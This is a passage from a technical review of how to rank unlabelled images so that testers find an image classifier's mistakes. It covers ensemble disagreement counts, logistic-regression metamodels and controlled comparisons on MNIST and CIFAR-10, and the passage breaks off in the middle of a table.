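However, the proof makes the strong assumption that the members' outputs on each input follow a beta distribution, a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1, whose two parameters have the same sum s for every input. If the mean output is μ, the variance is then μ(1 − μ)/(s + 1), which depends only on the mean. Two photographs with an average output of 0.5 must therefore have the same amount of disagreement. This rules out the contrast between the blurred photograph and the hairless cat, so the theorem does not show that disagreement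 is uninformative in such cases.

The order of averaging also matters for other uncertainty scores. The DeepGini score of the average output exceeds the average of the members' DeepGini scores by the sum of the variances of the class probabilities across members. This sum is C times the variance score of Ma and colleagues. With least confidence, the two orders give the same result whenever all members predict the same class.

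Anyone repeating a published experiment needs to know whether it averaged the models' uncertainty scores or averaged their outputs before computing the scores. Demir's thesis describes averaging the scores in its methods chapter, but averaging the outputs in its description of the first experiment.

### Counting disagreements with the model under test

The scores so far describe uncertainty within the ensemble. A tester, however, wants to find the errors of one particular network, the model under test, which may not be a member of the ensemble. Demir's *DE Variation Score*, here called the disagreement count, compares the two directly:

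disagreement count = number of ensemble members whose predicted class differs from that of the model under test.

With five members, the count runs from 0 to 5, and the photographs with the highest counts come first.

The difference matters most for images that someone has altered to fool the model under test. Suppose a small alteration to a photograph of a dog makes the model under test predict "cat" with a probability of 0.97. All five ensemble members still give "dog" a probability of 0.95 and "cat" 0.05. The scores are as follows.

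| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Least confidence of the model under test | 0.03 |
| Least confidence of the averaged ensemble output | 0.05 |
| Entropy of the averaged ensemble output | 0.199 |
| Mutual information between the members | 0 |
| Disagreement count | 5 out of 5 |

The ensemble is confident and correct while the model under test is confident and wrong, so every score except the count indicates a safe prediction. Only comparing their predicted classes reveals the conflict. Demir attributes this pattern to how attackers alter the images. They compute the alteration from the model under test, so it may not affect networks with different weights.

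The count can miss an error. If the alteration causes all five members to predict "cat" as well, the count is 0. A count of 5 does not prove an error, since the members may share a mistake that the model under test avoids. The count also does not reflect the members' confidence or whether they agree with one another. Against a prediction of "cat", it is 5 whether all five members predict "dog" or each predicts a different animal other than a cat.

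A more practical problem is that the count is coarse. With five members it can take only six values, so many photographs in a pool of 10,000 must tie. Suppose 300 photographs have a count of 3 or more and another 600 have a count of 2. A tester who can label 500 would take the 300 and then have to choose 200 of the 600 tied photographs. If the model under test mispredicts 240 of those 600, a random choice would find about 80 mispredictions, while a perfect choice would find 200. The tester can break ties with a finer score, such as the model's least confidence. Demir instead combines the count with another uncertainty score in a metamodel.

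### What ensembles achieve now, and what they cost

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compared a single vision transformer, a modern image classifier, with a deep ensemble of three on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It also tested Packed Ensembles and MIMO, two designs that reduce computation by fitting several small networks into one. The third column below gives the error rate on the 80% of images with the most confident predictions. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of all errors in the remaining 20%, the images that a tester able to label only that many would have chosen.

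| Classifier | Accuracy | Error rate in the most confident 80% | Share of its errors in the least confident 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67% | 9.81% | 59.4% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.19% | 8.54% | 61.6% |
| Packed Ensemble | 79.23% | 10.88% | 58.1% |
| MIMO | 80.59% | 9.63% | 60.3% |

The deep ensemble did best on every measure, but most of its advantage came from making fewer errors. Its ranking found only about two percentage points more of its errors than the single network's ranking did. The gain in recognising out-of-distribution images was also small. The AUC-ROC rose from 90.75% to 92.05% on datasets very different from ImageNet, and from 77.96% to 78.76% on more similar ones.

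These figures also measure how well each classifier ranks its own errors, but a tester needs the ensemble to rank the errors of a separate model under test. The controlled comparisons covered later measure this directly.

Monte Carlo dropout did worse in a second benchmark by Lafage and colleagues, where networks assigned a class to every pixel of a driving scene. Among the 80% of pixels with the most confident predictions, the error rate was 1.20% for a single network, 0.93% for a deep ensemble of four and 1.72% for Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs. Dropout detected out-of-distribution content better than the single network (an AUC-ROC of 83.16% compared with 81.34%), but the deep ensemble reached 84.03%.

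Most of the computation for a deep ensemble goes into training. Training five extra members takes about five times as much computation as training the model under test, although the runs can take place in parallel. Demir stopped at five because earlier research had found little improvement beyond that number. The tester also needs the training data and code, which the supplier of a finished model may not provide.

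Running the members takes less computation than training them. For a pool of 10,000 photographs, five members require 50,000 extra runs, while Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per photograph requires 500,000 but no new training. Tan and colleagues point out that developers often train many versions of a network while searching for a good design. A tester with access to those versions may be able to build an ensemble from them with little extra training.

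## How a metamodel learns to predict errors from uncertainty scores

A tester who has trained an ensemble can give each photograph in the pool two scores, the disagreement count and the least confidence of the model under test, and these often conflict. One photograph may have a least confidence of only 0.05 even though four of the five ensemble members disagree with the model, while another may have a least confidence of 0.40 even though all five agree with it. *Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks using Meta-Models with Uncertainty Metrics* (Demir, Betin Can and Surer, 2024) proposed learning from labelled examples how much weight to give each score. Its metamodel takes both scores for an input and outputs the probability that the model under test has mispredicted it. The tester then ranks the pool by that probability.

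### Building the metamodel

The method uses six networks: the model under test and five ensemble members of the same design. Demir's thesis describes the steps as follows.

1. Set aside labelled inputs that none of the six networks saw in training.
2. Run all six networks on each of these inputs.
3. Compute an uncertainty score from the class probabilities of the model under test, and the disagreement count from the predicted classes.
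4. Mark each input 1 if the model under test mispredicted it and 0 if it did not.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the two scores.
6. Run the six networks on the new pool, compute the same two scores for each input, put them into the regression and rank the pool from the highest output to the lowest.

The tester needs correct labels to build the metamodel, but not to rank a new pool with it.

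The labelled inputs have to be new to the networks because a network usually classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly and with high confidence. Those images would give the regression few errors to learn from, and the ensemble members would agree on them unusually often because they all trained on them.

Demir used the standard test sets of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10,000 images each. Demir randomly split each test set into two halves with the same number of images from every class, then trained the metamodel on one half and evaluated the rankings on the other. To create harder pools, Demir altered 2,000 images from the evaluation half, so no altered image was a version of one used to train the metamodel.

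There are three variants, and each has two inputs:

- least confidence and the disagreement count
- margin and the disagreement count
- entropy and the disagreement count

Demir chose these pairs after experiments with the individual scores. The disagreement count had been the best at finding mispredictions in pools with adversarial or out-of-distribution images. Least confidence, margin and entropy had failed on adversarial images when Demir computed them from the ensemble's outputs. The same three scores worked well on original and synthetic images when computed from the model under test, which took only one run per image. Demir hoped that each score in a pair would work where the other was weak.

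This means Demir chose the metamodel's inputs after seeing how the scores performed on similar kinds of altered images, made from some of the same datasets. Later comparisons on such images may therefore slightly favour the metamodel.

### From two scores to one probability

Logistic regression adds up the weighted scores and converts the sum to a probability:

z = b_0 + b_1 × least confidence + b_2 × disagreement count

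probability of a misprediction = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z can be any number, but the probability always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when z is 0 and rises with z. Fitting the model sets the intercept b_0 and the coefficients b_1 and b_2.

The coefficients in this example are invented:

z = −6 + 5 × least confidence + 0.9 × disagreement count.

| Input | Least confidence | Disagreement count | z | Probability of a misprediction |
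|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | −4.00 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | −2.15 | 0.104 |
| C | 0.40 | 4 | −0.40 | 0.401 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | −5.75 | 0.003 |

Least confidence alone would put A ahead of B, but the metamodel puts B ahead of A because four ensemble members disagree with the model's confident prediction. It also separates inputs that tie on one of the scores. B and C have the same disagreement count, for example, and C ranks higher because the model under test is less sure of it. (A probability of 0.018 is low for an input with a least confidence of 0.40, and a real fit might well give a higher one.)

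The ranking depends on only one thing about these three numbers. Changing b_0 adds the same amount to every z, so it cannot move one input past another. Multiplying b_1 and b_2 by the same positive number doesn't change the order either. Only the ratio between them matters, and here it is 0.9/5 = 0.18. The metamodel in the example therefore ranks inputs exactly as this sum would:

least confidence + 0.18 × disagreement count.

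One more disagreeing ensemble member affects the ranking as much as an extra 0.18 of least confidence. If this ratio were 0, inputs would be ranked by least confidence alone. Least confidence cannot exceed 0.9 in a ten-class model, so with any ratio above 0.9, inputs would be ranked by disagreement count, and least confidence would only break ties. The labelled data affect the ranking only by setting the ratio between these two extremes. A tester without labelled data could pick a ratio by hand.

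### How the fit chooses the coefficients

The standard way to fit a logistic regression is to choose the coefficients that make the observed marks as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the log loss, which for an input with mark y and predicted probability P is

−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)].

For input B, with P = 0.104, the loss is 0.11 if the model under test was right and 2.26 if it was wrong. Fitting adjusts b_0, b_1 and b_2 to minimise the total loss over all labelled inputs.

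At that point the slope of the total with respect to b_0 must be 0. This slope is the sum of P − y over all labelled inputs, so the predicted probabilities add up to the number of errors in the labelled data. If 395 of 5,000 images are mispredictions, the average output is exactly 0.079. If a new pool resembles the labelled data, the tester can add up the outputs for a selection to estimate how many mispredictions it will contain.

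### A single score gains nothing

Suppose the metamodel has least confidence as its only input. If b_1 is positive, a higher least confidence always gives a higher z and so a higher probability. The metamodel then ranks the test inputs in the same order as least confidence does, so TRC, APFD and AUC-ROC are also the same. With margin, the fit should produce a negative coefficient, which again gives the usual order. A metamodel can therefore improve the ranking only by combining scores.

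This holds for logistic regression because its output moves in only one direction as a score increases. A more flexible metamodel, such as a decision tree, could reorder inputs using a single score, but that would help only if errors were more common at some intermediate level of uncertainty than at a higher one.

When scores are combined, the gaps between their values matter as well as their order. The four usual scores rank a two-class pool identically on their own, but may rank it differently once the disagreement count is added. In a two-class model, margin is 1 − 2 × least confidence, so the variant that uses margin can represent exactly the same rankings as the one that uses least confidence. Entropy is a curved function of least confidence, so a dissenting member may count for more at one confidence level than at another.

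For the same reason, overconfidence that would be harmless in a ranking by least confidence can affect a metamodel. In the earlier example of three photographs, overconfidence shrinks the gap in least confidence between the first and the last from 0.35 to 0.099. At the ratio of 0.18, the gap was equivalent to about two dissenting members and is now equivalent to about half of one. Fitting the metamodel to labelled data can make up for much of this by raising b_1, but a single coefficient cannot undo a distortion that compresses some parts of the scale more than others.

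The choice of the first score seems to matter little. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues built the metamodel with DeepGini, least confidence and margin in turn, and its TRC stayed largely the same.

### How many errors there are to learn from

The metamodel works with just three numbers, but it can learn what errors look like only from the images the classifier gets wrong. An accurate classifier gets few wrong, even among five thousand labelled images. The table shows the expected number of errors in half the test set, based on each network's accuracy on the full set.

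| Dataset and model under test | Accuracy | Expected errors in 5,000 images | Labels needed for 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.15% | about 43 | about 2,350 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.10% | about 395 | about 250 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 28-10 | 78.76% | about 1,060 | about 95 |

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they predict rare diseases. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide for medical researchers, defines the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome as the number of cases with the less common result. By that measure, the MNIST metamodel has an effective sample size of 43. The guide also mentions a common rule of at least ten such cases for each coefficient, excluding the intercept, but notes that some researchers dispute it. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction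 Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, Van Smeden, Moons and colleagues (2018) aimed to improve on the rule with simulations that also varied how common the outcome was and how strongly the predictors were correlated.

Under the rule, a metamodel with two coefficients needs 20 errors, and Demir's labelled sets all contain more than that. A metamodel with six scores would need 60, which is more than the MNIST half is likely to contain. This metamodel's small number of inputs is therefore an advantage when the model under test is very accurate.

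Even so, 43 errors may leave the ratio between the coefficients uncertain. Many of the errors probably have both a high least-confidence score and a high disagreement count, and almost any ratio would rank those near the top. The ratio matters most for inputs like A and B, where the scores conflict. If a tenth of the 43 errors were confident predictions that several members disagreed with, the metamodel would learn how to rank such inputs mostly from about four images.

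### Rare errors do not require rebalancing

On MNIST, the regression trains on about 4,957 correct predictions and 43 errors. A metamodel that classified every prediction as correct would be right 99.15% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a metamodel works. Developers often rebalance such data by discarding common cases or repeating rare ones.

Training on equal numbers of errors and correct predictions does little for a tester who only wants a ranking. Suppose the tester keeps all 43 errors and a random 43 of the 4,957 correct predictions. The odds of an error then rise by a factor of 4,957/43, or about 115, at every combination of scores. In a logistic regression, this adds log 115, about 4.75, to the intercept. If the formula describes the data well, the other coefficients stay roughly the same. The probability would rise from 0.018 to 0.68 for input A and from 0.104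 to 0.93 for input B, so B would still rank above A. The probabilities would be too high to use for estimating the number of errors, and the coefficients would be less reliable because the model would be fitted to 86 images rather than 5,000.

Experiments on medical prediction had similar results. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* used simulations and a case study on diagnosing ovarian cancer to compare uncorrected logistic regressions with ones trained after discarding common cases, repeating rare ones, or creating artificial rare ones with SMOTE. The models trained on rebalanced data all strongly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome, and none had a higher AUC-ROC than the uncorrected models.

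### Scores that overlap

Least confidence and the disagreement count are correlated, since a difficult photograph tends to lower the confidence of the model under test and increase disagreement among the ensemble members. The more strongly two scores are correlated, the harder it is to estimate each one's weight from the labelled data.

Suppose that the disagreement count in the labelled data is nearly always about five times the least confidence, so that an input with a least confidence of 0.40 has a count of 2. The invented coefficients 5 and 0.9 then give almost the same outputs on those data as 8 and 0.3, because 5 + 5 × 0.9 and 8 + 5 × 0.3 both equal 9.5. The two fits differ only on inputs that break the pattern. (The intercept is −6 in both.)

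| Coefficients for least confidence and count | Typical input (0.40, 2) | Input A (0.40, 0) | Input B (0.05, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.104 |
| 8 and 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.012 |

The first fit ranks B above A, and the second does the opposite. Real labelled data would contain inputs like A and B, but perhaps only a few.

Some pairs of scores overlap far more than Demir's. For instance, *ShiftGuard* (2026) fits a logistic regression to least confidence and entropy, both computed from the same class probabilities of a single ten-class image classifier. A second version adds the distance between an image's internal network features and the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class. This third score can contain information that the class probabilities lack.

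*ShiftGuard* also adds an L2 penalty to the loss, which grows with the size of the coefficients and so discourages extreme weights on overlapping scores. It first puts all the scores on a common scale. The disagreement count runs from 0 to 5 and least confidence only from 0 to 0.9 in a ten-class model, so least confidence needs a larger coefficient to have the same influence. A penalty on the unscaled scores would therefore favour the count. In the example above, where many pairs of coefficients fit equally well, this penalty is smallest when the coefficients are about 0.37 for least confidence and 1.83 for the count.

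Overlap between uncertainty scores can also give one of them a weight with the wrong sign, so that more uncertainty lowers the predicted risk of an error. The regression in *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) avoids this by allowing only nonnegative weights. It combines six signals about predicted diagnoses of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, including entropy, the closeness of the top two probabilities and disagreement between models.

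A metamodel that combines several uncertainty scores may predict errors no better than the best single score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) fits a logistic regression to five signals and compares it with each signal alone on validation data. If a single signal does better, it replaces the regression, as happened in some cases. A tester can make the same check by holding back some labelled inputs, fitting the metamodel on the rest and comparing its ranking of the held-back inputs with a ranking by least confidence. If the held-back set contains only a few errors, however, the result could easily be due to chance.

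### Weights from ordinary images, pools of altered ones

Demir fitted the metamodels on ordinary test images and then also used them to rank pools that contained rotated, shifted, blurred, brightened or darkened, adversarial and artificially generated images. The error rate in such a pool can be much higher than in the labelled data. That alone makes the predicted probabilities too low but doesn't necessarily harm the ranking. If the odds of an error rise by the same factor for every combination of scores, the effect is equivalent to changing the intercept, which doesn't affect the order.

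A change in how well the two scores predict errors is more serious. In an adversarial pool, many inputs look like B, with a confident prediction that most ensemble members disagree with, and a large share of them may be errors. The count should then get more weight than it did on ordinary images. Another kind of alteration might make the ensemble members misclassify many photographs that the model under test still classifies correctly, and the count should then get less weight. The metamodel weights the two scores in the same ratio for both pools because it has no labels from either.

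Overlapping scores make this worse. Ordinary images may provide little evidence on how to rank inputs like A and B, and a pool of altered images may be full of them. The metamodel can still do well there if its coefficient for the count is large enough, but good results on ordinary images would not confirm that it is. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested the metamodel on corrupted images, its results varied considerably between datasets and types of corruption. (A later section gives the figures.)

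Labelled data from the new setting would help, but may be scarce. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues worked with fine-tuned networks, which developers train on a large dataset and then on a smaller one from the setting where they will use the network. Developers often fine-tune because they cannot afford to label more data from that setting, which also leaves little data for training a metamodel. For their own error predictor, the researchers added only those labelled images from the original test set that an out-of-distribution detector rated as similar to the new data.

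### What the labels and the ensemble cost

In Demir's method, the labels come from the test set that developers had already used to evaluate the model. A tester who has such a set can build the metamodel without labelling more inputs. Without one, the tester would have to label 5,000 inputs to follow the method, which is ten times the labelling budget of 500 in the running example.

Suppose the tester uses half of the 500 labels on a random sample of photographs to train the metamodel. At 92% accuracy, the 250 photographs include about 20 mispredictions, just enough by the rule of ten per coefficient. Even if every photograph the metamodel then selected were mispredicted, the total would be about 270. Ranking by least confidence found about 275 with all 500 labels in the earlier example of a calibrated model. With a training sample of 100 photographs, the metamodel would need to find about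 267 mispredictions with the remaining 400 labels to match that result, and its training data would include only about eight mispredictions.

The work of building a metamodel is easier to justify over several pools, because the tester can use it to rank any number of new pools for the same model under test. A random labelled sample also gives a fair estimate of that model's accuracy on similar data. But if developers retrain the model under test, its scores and errors change, so the tester has to run it on the labelled set again and refit the regression.

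Most of the computation goes into the ensemble, since the regression fits only three numbers. For the largest network that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested, a ResNet152 on CIFAR-100, training the five members and fitting the regression took about 130 minutes. Their own error predictor, which needs no ensemble, took about 15 minutes to train. Ranking the 10,000 test images then took 382 seconds with the metamodel and 26 seconds with least confidence. People would need much longer than the metamodel's six minutes to label even a few hundred images, so the training time and the supply of labelled data are the larger obstacles.

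## Controlled comparisons of uncertainty scores on image classifiers

An ensemble is worth the extra computation only if it finds more mispredictions than the output of the model under test. Researchers check this by ranking the same benchmark pool with each method, without using the labels, and comparing how early the mispredictions appear in each ranking. A random order is the baseline. The network and the pool stay the same, so any difference in results must come from the ranking.

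### Two rivals: neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

*Neuron coverage* adapts the conventional software-testing practice of measuring what share of a program's statements the tests execute. In its basic form, an input covers a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold, and the input's coverage is the share of neurons it covers. A tester can rank images by coverage, or repeatedly pick the image that covers the most neurons not yet covered. Some variants instead count neurons whose output falls outside the range seen in training, or the k most active neurons in each layer.

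*Surprise adequacy* compares the outputs of a network's neurons on a new image, called its activations, with those on the training images. It has two versions:

- *Likelihood-based surprise adequacy* estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class cluster around the new image's activations. A low density means high surprise.
- *Distance-based surprise adequacy* finds the closest training image of the predicted class, a, and then the training image of any other class that is closest to a, called b. The score is the distance from the new image to a, divided by the distance from a to b.

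If a new image is 3 units from a, and a is 6 units from b, the distance-based score is 0.5. At 9 units from a, the score would be 1.5. Unlike the likelihood-based version, which uses only the predicted class, the distance-based version accounts for how near the other classes are.

### Early comparisons

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with neuron coverage methods for ranking the 10,000 MNIST test images, using LeNet-5. They measured normalised APFD, on which a random order scores about 0.5. DeepGini scored 0.984, and no coverage method scored above 0.66. One problem with coverage is that it quickly reaches its maximum. At a threshold of 0.75, 22 images covered every neuron that the whole test set could cover, so newly covered neurons could not be used to rank the other 9,978. Some coverage methods were also very slow, with one taking over nine hours to rank the images, compared with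 less than half a second for DeepGini.

(Top-k coverage scored only 0.023, close to a perfectly reversed order. It leaves nearly all images tied, and breaking ties at random would give about 0.5, so the low score probably reflects how the experiment handled ties.)

Feng and colleagues tested surprise adequacy only as a form of coverage, which favors selections with many levels of surprise. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* instead put the most surprising images first, and the gap between surprise and the uncertainty scores almost disappeared. It tested four MNIST-trained networks on digits from EMNIST, a larger collection. For the most accurate network, RAUC was 0.948 for entropy, 0.943 for distance-based surprise and 0.936 for Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs. For the least accurate, all three were between 0.879 and 0.881.

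All three methods therefore worked less well on the weaker network, which was right on only 72.90% of the images. The scores understate the difference, because a random order would have a RAUC of about 0.58 for this network and 0.51 for the most accurate one. The experiments also included two networks that estimate an aircraft's position and angle relative to the centre line of a taxiway. These networks have no class probabilities, but ranking inputs by the variance of their outputs over 100 dropout runs gave RAUCs of 0.862 and 0.776.

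Ma and colleagues measured how strongly each score correlates with mispredictions. For uncertainty scores, the correlation was about 0.4 on original test images and 0.6 after adding adversarial images. Much of this increase comes from the higher error rate rather than from better ranking. Their main measure, the Kendall correlation, compares the order of the scores with a variable with only two values, right and wrong. If no two images have the same score, the correlation cannot exceed √(2e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate.

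On the original CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 7.7%, which limits the correlation to at most 0.38. The highest class probability reached a correlation of 0.32, or 85% of that ceiling. When Ma and colleagues added 5,000 adversarial images, the error rate rose to about 38% and the ceiling to 0.69. With one common attack, the correlation rose to 0.66, or 97% of the ceiling. AUC-ROC rose from about 0.93 to 0.98, so the ranking was already good on ordinary images.

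The results for surprise adequacy depended heavily on how the researchers computed it. In the first version of the paper, which used a different formula, the correlation for distance-based surprise on CIFAR-10 was below 0.01. In a later version, Ma and colleagues used the formula above and publicly available code, and the correlation on a similar network was 0.27. The correlation for the highest class probability was still higher, at 0.36. For basic neuron coverage, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.24 across eight combinations of network and dataset.

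### Demir's 2023 experiment

Demir compared more methods on a wider range of pools, in an experiment first published in 2023. The four networks were LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 for MNIST, and ResNet-32 and VGG-19 for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, Demir drew 1,000 original test images, with equal numbers from every class, and added other images to make three pools:

- *Transformed*: 1,000 blurred versions of the originals, 1,000 with changed brightness, 1,000 shifted and 1,000 rotated.
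- *Generated*: 1,000 images from each of several generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images resembling the training data. There were two such networks for CIFAR-10 and three for MNIST, and Demir labelled their images by hand.
- *Adversarial*: 1,000 images from each of three attacks on the model under test.

Demir then used a variational autoencoder to filter out images that seemed out-of-distribution. This type of network learns to compress and reconstruct the training images, and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. It separated MNIST digits from pictures of clothing almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10 it was much less reliable, rejecting 17.6% of ordinary test images and accepting about 16.5% of photographs of house numbers. A fourth pool for each dataset combined all the images, including those the filter had rejected.

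Each of the nine uncertainty strategies paired one of three scores (least confidence, margin or entropy) with one of three sources of class probabilities: the model under test, a deep ensemble of five networks, or five runs of a Flipout network. Demir compared them with DeepGini, both kinds of surprise adequacy, and *multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization* (MCP), which groups images by their two most probable classes and selects evenly from the groups.

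The table gives APFD for ResNet-32, averaged over five repetitions with different seed images. The pools have different error rates, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Generated | Transformed | Adversarial | Combined, with out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.491 | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.503 |
| Model under test, entropy | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.676 | 0.598 |
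| Model under test, least confidence | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.675 | 0.602 |
| Model under test, margin | 0.807 | 0.823 | 0.674 | 0.598 |
| DeepGini | 0.811 | 0.828 | 0.676 | 0.603 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.603 | 0.645 |
| Ensemble, least confidence | 0.823 | 0.827 | 0.603 | 0.642 |
| Flipout, entropy | 0.775 | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.627 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
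| Distance-based surprise | 0.785 | 0.772 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| MCP | 0.742 | 0.771 | 0.621 | 0.600 |

### Generated and transformed images: a small gain from the ensemble

On generated images, ensemble least confidence had the highest APFD, at 0.823, compared with 0.812 for entropy from the model under test. Ensemble entropy beat the tested model's own entropy by 0.009 to 0.013 on the generated pools of all four networks. An ensemble helps when the model under test is confidently wrong and some of the other networks disagree. The small gain suggests that such images were uncommon here, and that ResNet-32's output was uncertain for most of the images it got wrong.

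The Flipout strategies did worse than the model's own output in both pools. Their scores come from a separately trained network with some layers replaced, so they measure that network's uncertainty instead of the tested model's. The ensemble has the same drawback, but its members have the same design as the tested model and their errors vary more.

MCP scores lower because it selects images evenly across pairs of classes that the model could confuse. If ResNet-32 often confuses cats with dogs but rarely confuses ships with frogs, MCP still has to include ship–frog images that the model probably classified correctly.

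Likelihood-based surprise scored only 0.661 on generated images. An unusual image can be easy to classify, and an image halfway between a cat and a dog may have fairly ordinary activations. Distance-based surprise takes the nearest other class into account, which may partly explain its higher score of 0.785. On VGG-19's generated images, however, likelihood-based surprise reached 0.787, slightly above entropy from the model under test. How well it works seems to depend on the network and perhaps on which layer supplies the activations. Demir used the second-to-last layer.

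### Adversarial images: the ensemble falls behind

On adversarial images, the ensemble's entropy fell to 0.603, compared with 0.676 for the model under test. The ensemble also did worse on the other three networks. This is probably because an attack on the model under test can leave the ensemble members confident and correct, as in the earlier example of an altered dog photograph, so their low uncertainty puts the image near the end of the queue.

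The model's own output was more useful, probably because the Carlini–Wagner attack dominated this pool. The filter had kept 83.5% of the images from that attack but removed most of those from the other two. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a very small change that makes the model fail. An image altered just enough to cross a decision boundary is still near it, so the top two class probabilities should be close to each other.

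Measured by RAUC, which adjusts for the highest score possible in each pool, only the ensemble did much worse on adversarial images than on generated ones. Under APFD, which lacks this adjustment, both methods appear to do much worse.

| RAUC over the whole pool, ResNet-32 | Generated | Transformed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test, entropy | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
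| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Small differences between these columns mean little. Even a random order has a higher RAUC when more of the pool is mispredicted, and some of Demir's whole-pool RAUC values are lower than the APFD of the same ranking, which is impossible by definition. Demir also reports 13.5% accuracy for ResNet-32 on the adversarial pool. With that many errors, a perfect order would have an APFD of about 0.57, but the first table gives 0.676. The 13.5% figure probably excludes the original images in the pool.

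### Out-of-distribution images: the ensemble moves ahead again

The combined pool includes the images that the filter had rejected, including most of the images from the other two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. In this pool, distance-based surprise scored highest, at 0.659. Ensemble entropy scored 0.645, and entropy from the model under test scored 0.598.

These attacks can push an image far beyond the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method makes a single change of a fixed size, while projected gradient descent took 40 steps and can keep altering the image after the prediction has changed. The model under test may then be very confident in the wrong class, so uncertainty scores based on its output rank the image near the end. Larger changes are also more likely to disturb the ensemble members, which makes their outputs less certain. Distance-based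 surprise can rank such an image highly if its activations are unlike those of the training images, however confident the output is. These explanations fit the results, but the experiment cannot test them separately because the combined pool contains every kind of image.

The same reversal occurred on LeNet-1 and VGG-19 but not on LeNet-5, where least confidence from the model under test scored 0.817, the ensemble 0.794, and distance-based surprise 0.815. An ensemble is therefore not always the better choice when a pool contains out-of-distribution images.

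Demir also reports how many mispredictions a tester would find by labelling the first 40% of a pool. On CIFAR-10, ensemble entropy found 93% of them in the generated pool but 61% in the combined pool. Demir describes the uncertainty scores' performance on the combined pool as close to random sampling, which seems too harsh. The CIFAR-10 networks mispredicted about 51% of that pool, so the first 40% could contain at most 79% of the mispredictions. Random selection would find 40%, so the ensemble's result is about halfway between random and perfect selection.

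### The choice of formula matters most for the first labels

Least confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini, all computed from the output of the model under test, differed by at most 0.005 in APFD within each of ResNet-32's four pools. Switching from the model's output to the ensemble's changed APFD by up to 0.073, so the source of the probabilities affected APFD far more than the choice of formula did.

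But RAUC over the whole pool can mask differences between uncertainty scores on the highest-ranked images, so the next table gives RAUC for the first 100 images only.

| RAUC over the first 100 images, ResNet-32 | Generated | Transformed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepGini | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Least confidence | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Margin | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

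Margin did much worse than the other three scores. It ranks near-ties between two classes first, even when the model gives the other classes almost no probability. The other three rank images higher when the probability is spread over several classes. As explained earlier, such images are more likely to be misclassified if the model's probabilities are right.

By the first 1,000 images, the gap between entropy and margin had shrunk to between 0.02 and 0.04. Margin also came last of the four on VGG-19 at 100 images, but it had the highest RAUC on LeNet-1's transformed digits, 0.58 compared with 0.50 for entropy. For a tester with a very small budget and a classifier like the two CIFAR-10 networks, entropy or DeepGini seems a safer choice than margin.

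### Small images and artificial pools

These comparisons used very small images from two datasets with only ten classes each. MNIST digits are 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32. The networks are also old and mostly small. LeNet-1 has 3,246 parameters, and ResNet-32 has about 460,000. Larger classifiers may be overconfident in different ways, so the exact differences between methods may not carry over to them.

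Before filtering, each transformed pool contained 5,000 images but only 1,000 different subjects, because it included each original and four altered versions of it. If the model misclassifies one version, it may well misclassify the others, so a single subject can change the number of mispredictions a method finds by several.

Labels are another source of doubt. Demir gave each transformed image the label of its original, although shifting an image by up to 30% could move part of the object out of view. Some generated images may also have been hard to assign to one class. Whether the model misclassified such an image depends on which label the person labelling it chose. These images could therefore make uncertainty ranking look good while exposing little weakness in the model.

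Demir also chose how many images of each kind to put in the pools, and the results depend on that mix. A pool with more Carlini–Wagner images would favour the model's own scores over the ensemble's, while one with more heavily altered images might do the opposite. A tester usually does not know the mix before labelling, but may know where the images came from. If they are photographs from a company's own cameras and there is no reason to suspect an attack, the transformed pool is probably the closest match. On that pool, ResNet-32's own entropy did almost as well as the ensemble's, and it does not require training five more networks.

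## Controlled tests of metamodels and other learned error predictors

No single score did best on every pool in Demir's 2023 experiment, so a tester who does not know what a pool contains has a reason to combine scores, as the metamodel does. If the metamodel then finds more mispredictions, this may be because it combines the ensemble's disagreement with the model's own uncertainty and so has more information than any one score, because it learns from labelled examples how to weight them, or both. The difference matters because labels are scarce, and a fixed formula could combine the same scores without them.

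### Demir's own evaluation

Demir tested the metamodel on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training it on half of each test set and building four pools from the other half.

| Pool | Original images | Added images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | none |
| Generated | 2,000 | 3,000 from generative adversarial networks |
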